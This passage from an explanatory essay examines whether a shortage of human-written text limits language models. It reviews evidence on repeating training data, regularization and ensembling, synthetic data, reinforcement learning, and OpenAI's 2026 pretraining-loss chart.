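If all of the text is good enough to use, 15 trillion tokens are enough for compute-optimal training of a model with roughly 700 billion parameters, and 30 trillion are enough for one with 1.4 trillion. The shortage therefore begins at models more than ten times larger than the post estimated, but it still exists. A ten-trillion-parameter model would need 216 trillion tokens, or 144 trillion by the corrected formula, and Google's entire index may hold only a few hundred trillion, including text too poor to use.

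## The conclusion that data is the bottleneck: reception and later tests

If a shortage of text accounts for most of the loss that developers can still remove, and they can't find much more text, then building larger models will bring only small gains. That is the inference from the two premises to the conclusion that data is the bottleneck. The Chinchilla law has nothing in it about where tokens come from, so the inference also needs three assumptions:

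- Developers use each piece of text once.
- Only text written by people counts towards D.
- A model learns a fixed amount from each token, so B and β keep the values that DeepMind measured.

If any of these is false, developers can lower the data term without finding new human text. They may also be able to improve a model in ways that its loss doesn't measure.

### Reception

The post was popular on LessWrong. Users of the site vote each year on the best posts of an earlier year, and *Voting Results for the 2022 Review* ranks it 24th of the 168 posts that reached the final vote, out of 5,330 published in 2022. *2022 (and All Time) Posts by Pingback Count* lists the post with a karma score (LessWrong's total of readers' votes) of 403 and 18 links from other posts.

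Researchers at Epoch AI took up both premises: Villalobos and colleagues re-estimated the stock of text, and Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the law.

### Using the same text again

Before 2023, most large language models made a single pass through their training text, and some researchers advised against reusing any. Galactica, a 120-billion-parameter model, had trained for 4.25 epochs and improved throughout. But its developers had not compared it with a model trained on fresh text using the same compute, so it was unknown how much repetition hurt performance.

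Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues made that comparison in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023). They trained more than 400 models, with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, on parts of C4, a collection of web text. In one set of experiments, every model of a given size processed the same number of tokens, but some repeated a smaller amount of unique text. The largest had 8.7 billion parameters and processed 178 billion tokens. When it made four passes through 44 billion unique tokens, its final loss was just 0.5% higher than when none of the text was repeated.

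The researchers then adapted the Chinchilla law to repetition by replacing D with the amount of fresh text that the repeated text is worth:

D′ = U + U × R\* × (1 − e^(−R/R\*))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repetitions after the first pass, and R\* is a constant, which they estimated at about 15. The formula gives these values:

| Epochs | Value in fresh text, as a multiple of the collection |
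|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 3.7 |
| 9 | 7.2 |
| 16 | 10.5 |
| 40 | 14.9 |
| Unlimited | 16 |

The first few repetitions of a text collection are nearly as good as new text. Later ones help less and less, and no amount of repetition makes a collection more useful than 16 times as much unrepeated text.

This greatly changes the figures in the original argument. Four passes through MassiveText's 2.35 trillion tokens would be about as useful as 8.7 trillion fresh tokens, enough for a compute-optimal model of about 410 billion parameters instead of the 112 billion that one pass supports. Nine passes through RedPajama-v2's 30 trillion tokens would be equivalent to 216 trillion fresh ones, the amount the best-run method gives for a model of ten trillion parameters. This second estimate extrapolates very far from experiments with 178 billion tokens, and it assumes that all of RedPajama-v2 is good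 enough to repeat nine times.

It also covers only the data term. Muennighoff and colleagues found that when unique text is scarce and has to be repeated, extra parameters lose their value even faster than extra epochs do. A developer with a fixed collection should therefore put most additional compute into more passes rather than a bigger model. In a test with 25 billion unique tokens and a budget of 9.3 × 10^21 operations, a model with 27% fewer parameters than the Chinchilla-optimal one reached a lower loss.

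### Unlimited compute and a fixed collection

A model trained for too many passes over the same text can overfit, meaning it starts to memorise that text and gets worse at predicting anything else. The formula above leaves out overfitting, and it badly underestimated the loss of models trained for 44 epochs. Muennighoff and colleagues expected that better regularization, meaning techniques that discourage memorising, could prevent this.

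Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, tested this with only 200 million tokens. With the usual settings, a model of 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one of 600 million, even when they tuned the number of epochs. They then raised the weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero during training. The best value for their largest models was more than 30 times the standard one. The loss then fell steadily as the models grew, and they extrapolated the trend to a loss of 3.43 for a model of unlimited size.

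They got below that figure by training several models on the same text, each with different starting weights and text order, and averaging their predictions. Together, three 300-million-parameter models did better than the predicted limit for a single model of any size. The best predicted result came from using both larger models and more of them. The standard method would need 5.17 times as much text to match it, even with unlimited compute.

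The 3.43 figure corresponds to the floor E + B/D^β in the Chinchilla law. In the original argument, only more text can lower this floor, but Kim and colleagues lowered it by changing the training method.

The loss still has a floor, though, and more text would lower it further. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) accordingly treats the best achievable loss as depending on model size and the number of unique tokens when compute is no longer a constraint.

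MassiveText is nearly 12,000 times the size of the collection Kim and colleagues used, so it is uncertain how far the savings carry over to large models. Kim and colleagues repeated the experiments with somewhat more text and expect the savings to persist. In *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026) used an even smaller collection of 100 million tokens. They cut the loss by more than 0.15 compared with earlier recipes, using settings they had predicted from smaller runs.

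Developers repeat text in practice. The training recipe in *Loop the Loopies!* (2026), for models of 6 and 20 billion parameters, starts with four passes through 570 billion tokens of high-quality web text. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) describes models trained on German, which has much less text available than English. Even well past four passes through a carefully chosen subset, a model still outperformed one trained on new, randomly chosen text.

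However, models trained on only the best text can run out of it. *Introspective X Training* (2026) sorted training text into quality tiers and found that models trained only on the top tier began to get worse beyond about 10^21 operations, a five-hundredth of Gopher's training compute, because they had used up that text and were overfitting to it. Adding the lower tiers helped, and helped more as compute grew.

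*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) questions whether developers with enough compute need to filter at all. The researchers shrank a web crawl and its filtered versions by the same factor, then trained models on each with increasing compute. Models trained on unfiltered text did worse at small compute budgets, but the gap closed for large models trained for long enough. If that holds at full scale, most estimates of the stock of usable text are too low, because they count only what passes a filter designed for smaller models.

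### Text that models write

Developers use a lot of synthetic data, which is text that a language model has generated or rewritten for another model to train on. After four passes through web text, *Loop the Loopies!* trains on a pool of 1.26 trillion tokens that includes synthetic reasoning and 222 billion tokens of synthetic web text. Of the synthetic web text, 197 billion tokens are a 16% sample of one collection, so the full collection must hold about 1.2 trillion tokens, more than twice the size of the high-quality web text used in the first stage.

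These numbers show that synthetic text is plentiful, but they don't show that it can replace human text. A model can only write from what it has already learned, so its output might add very little. Kim and colleagues found some evidence that it does add something. A new 300-million-parameter model reached a lower loss when they trained it with the help of another model of the same size and design. But the experiment was small, and it is weak evidence on whether a developer could double a collection of 15 trillion tokens this way.

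Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, call this question crucial and say they did not test it. If synthetic data turns out to help only a little, they expect the main source of pretraining progress to stall, though they see no active reason to think it will.

### Learning from checked answers

Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, is no longer the only expensive part of training. In reinforcement learning with checkable answers, a model attempts problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming, a program checks the results, and training makes the approaches that succeed more likely. Because the model produces its own training material, developers need problems and reliable checks for this stage rather than trillions of words.

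The gains can be large even when the pretraining loss barely changes. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models with roughly the same pretraining loss, GPT-4o and the later reasoning model o3. GPT-4o scored 127 on a scale of general capability and o3 scored 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

According to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), Jared Kaplan also wrote that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly increased capability with almost no change in loss. Kaplan led the 2020 scaling-law paper and is now Anthropic's chief science officer.

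Progress across the industry fits this too. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its capabilities index, which combines many tests, rose almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two. The speed-up began in 2024, around when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, three of four measures showed a speed-up. The exception was a programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning had not focused on. Models also began using more compute per answer in the same months, so the index can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

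nostalgebraist has joined this debate. On *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of short comments, nostalgebraist pointed out in November 2026 that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had each sped up about twofold, but at different times, OpenAI's in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. Some people attributed Anthropic's speed-up to AI agents helping with research. nostalgebraist asked why it should not simply be the reinforcement-learning gain arriving a year later.

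This does not contradict the Chinchilla law, which is a formula for pretraining loss, but it weakens the inference from "text limits the loss" to "text limits language models".

### How much a model learns from each token

Patel and Han tested the assumption that learning per token is fixed fairly directly. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a public training recipe and a public text collection, then trained small models using different combinations of recipe and text. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, since loss isn't comparable between models trained on different text. Better text cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7.

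How much a model learns from a token therefore depends heavily on the token. The original collection, OpenWebText, had about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Later collections were far larger and used classifiers trained to predict which pages would help a model. But Patel and Han used at most 10^19 operations, about a fifty-thousandth of Gopher's budget, and they suspect that the choice of text matters less for large models.

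The best evidence at the largest scales is a chart that OpenAI released in November 2026. It appeared in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, in which Pachocki (2026) argued that AI companies should use pretraining loss as a shared measure of progress for safety purposes. The chart covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of OpenAI's code, which the company had kept out of training. A summary by overfeed.news, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a later model that produced major results in mathematics. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct next token.

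Most of the recent fall happened quickly. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the chart. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times faster. Techkoll gives METR's range for the speedup as four to ten times, depending on how one draws the lines. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear, partly because its loss had been falling more steadily before.

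Under the Chinchilla law with fixed constants, steady growth in parameters and text makes the loss fall more and more slowly. An acceleration means that growth sped up, training became more efficient, or both. In *gw's Shortform* on LessWrong, gw (2026) argued that the default explanation should be delayed growth, because OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then, in early 2026, applied two years of ordinary research and a lot of unused compute at once.

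The chart doesn't show how much of this came from data, because it gives dates but no parameter counts, token counts or training compute. Raschka (2026) would like to see the same losses plotted against compute (*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). Even that plot wouldn't separate the effect of new human text from the effects of repeated text, synthetic text or better training methods.

The measurements have other weaknesses. The test sample is small and consists entirely of code, so a developer could lower this loss by adding code to the training mixture, without the model learning more per token in general. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, also reports a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artifact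 of the measurement, but the blog's author doubts this.

If the measurements are sound, the chart shows that OpenAI's loss had not reached a floor. The blog notes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Larger pretraining runs were reported to be disappointing during that time, and Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) notes that people mostly blamed a lack of good text. It adds that the public evidence would look the same if there was enough good text but more training on it helped little. The fall in loss in 2026 is evidence against either problem being a permanent limit.

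### Does data still bind?

The best argument that data limits language models is about growth rates. Kim and colleagues put annual growth at 3% for web text and fourfold for pretraining compute. If parameters and tokens should grow equally, the text needed for compute-optimal training doubles every year. At that rate, training for four epochs postpones a shortage by about two years, and the 5.17-fold saving postpones it by about two and a half. Even unlimited repetition, equivalent to at most 16 times the text, postpones it by only about four years. Each of these gains is available once, while demand keeps doubling. Only something that keeps improving, such as synthetic data or more learning per token, could keep up indefinitely.

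The rise of reinforcement learning in 2024 and 2025 doesn't refute this either. It is roughly what one would expect if text had become a constraint on pretraining, since developers who can't find enough good text have a reason to use their compute elsewhere.

The results of developers' return to pretraining are evidence against a data bottleneck. Four years after the post, OpenAI's loss was falling faster than at any time since GPT-3.5, and capability had risen a great deal even while the loss was flat. The argument that text was nearly exhausted at 112 billion parameters gives no reason to expect either. For the years up to 2026, these results are stronger evidence than the growth-rate argument, which relies on projections. They are much weaker evidence about later years, because nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the loss fell because the company found more human text or because it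 learned to do without it.
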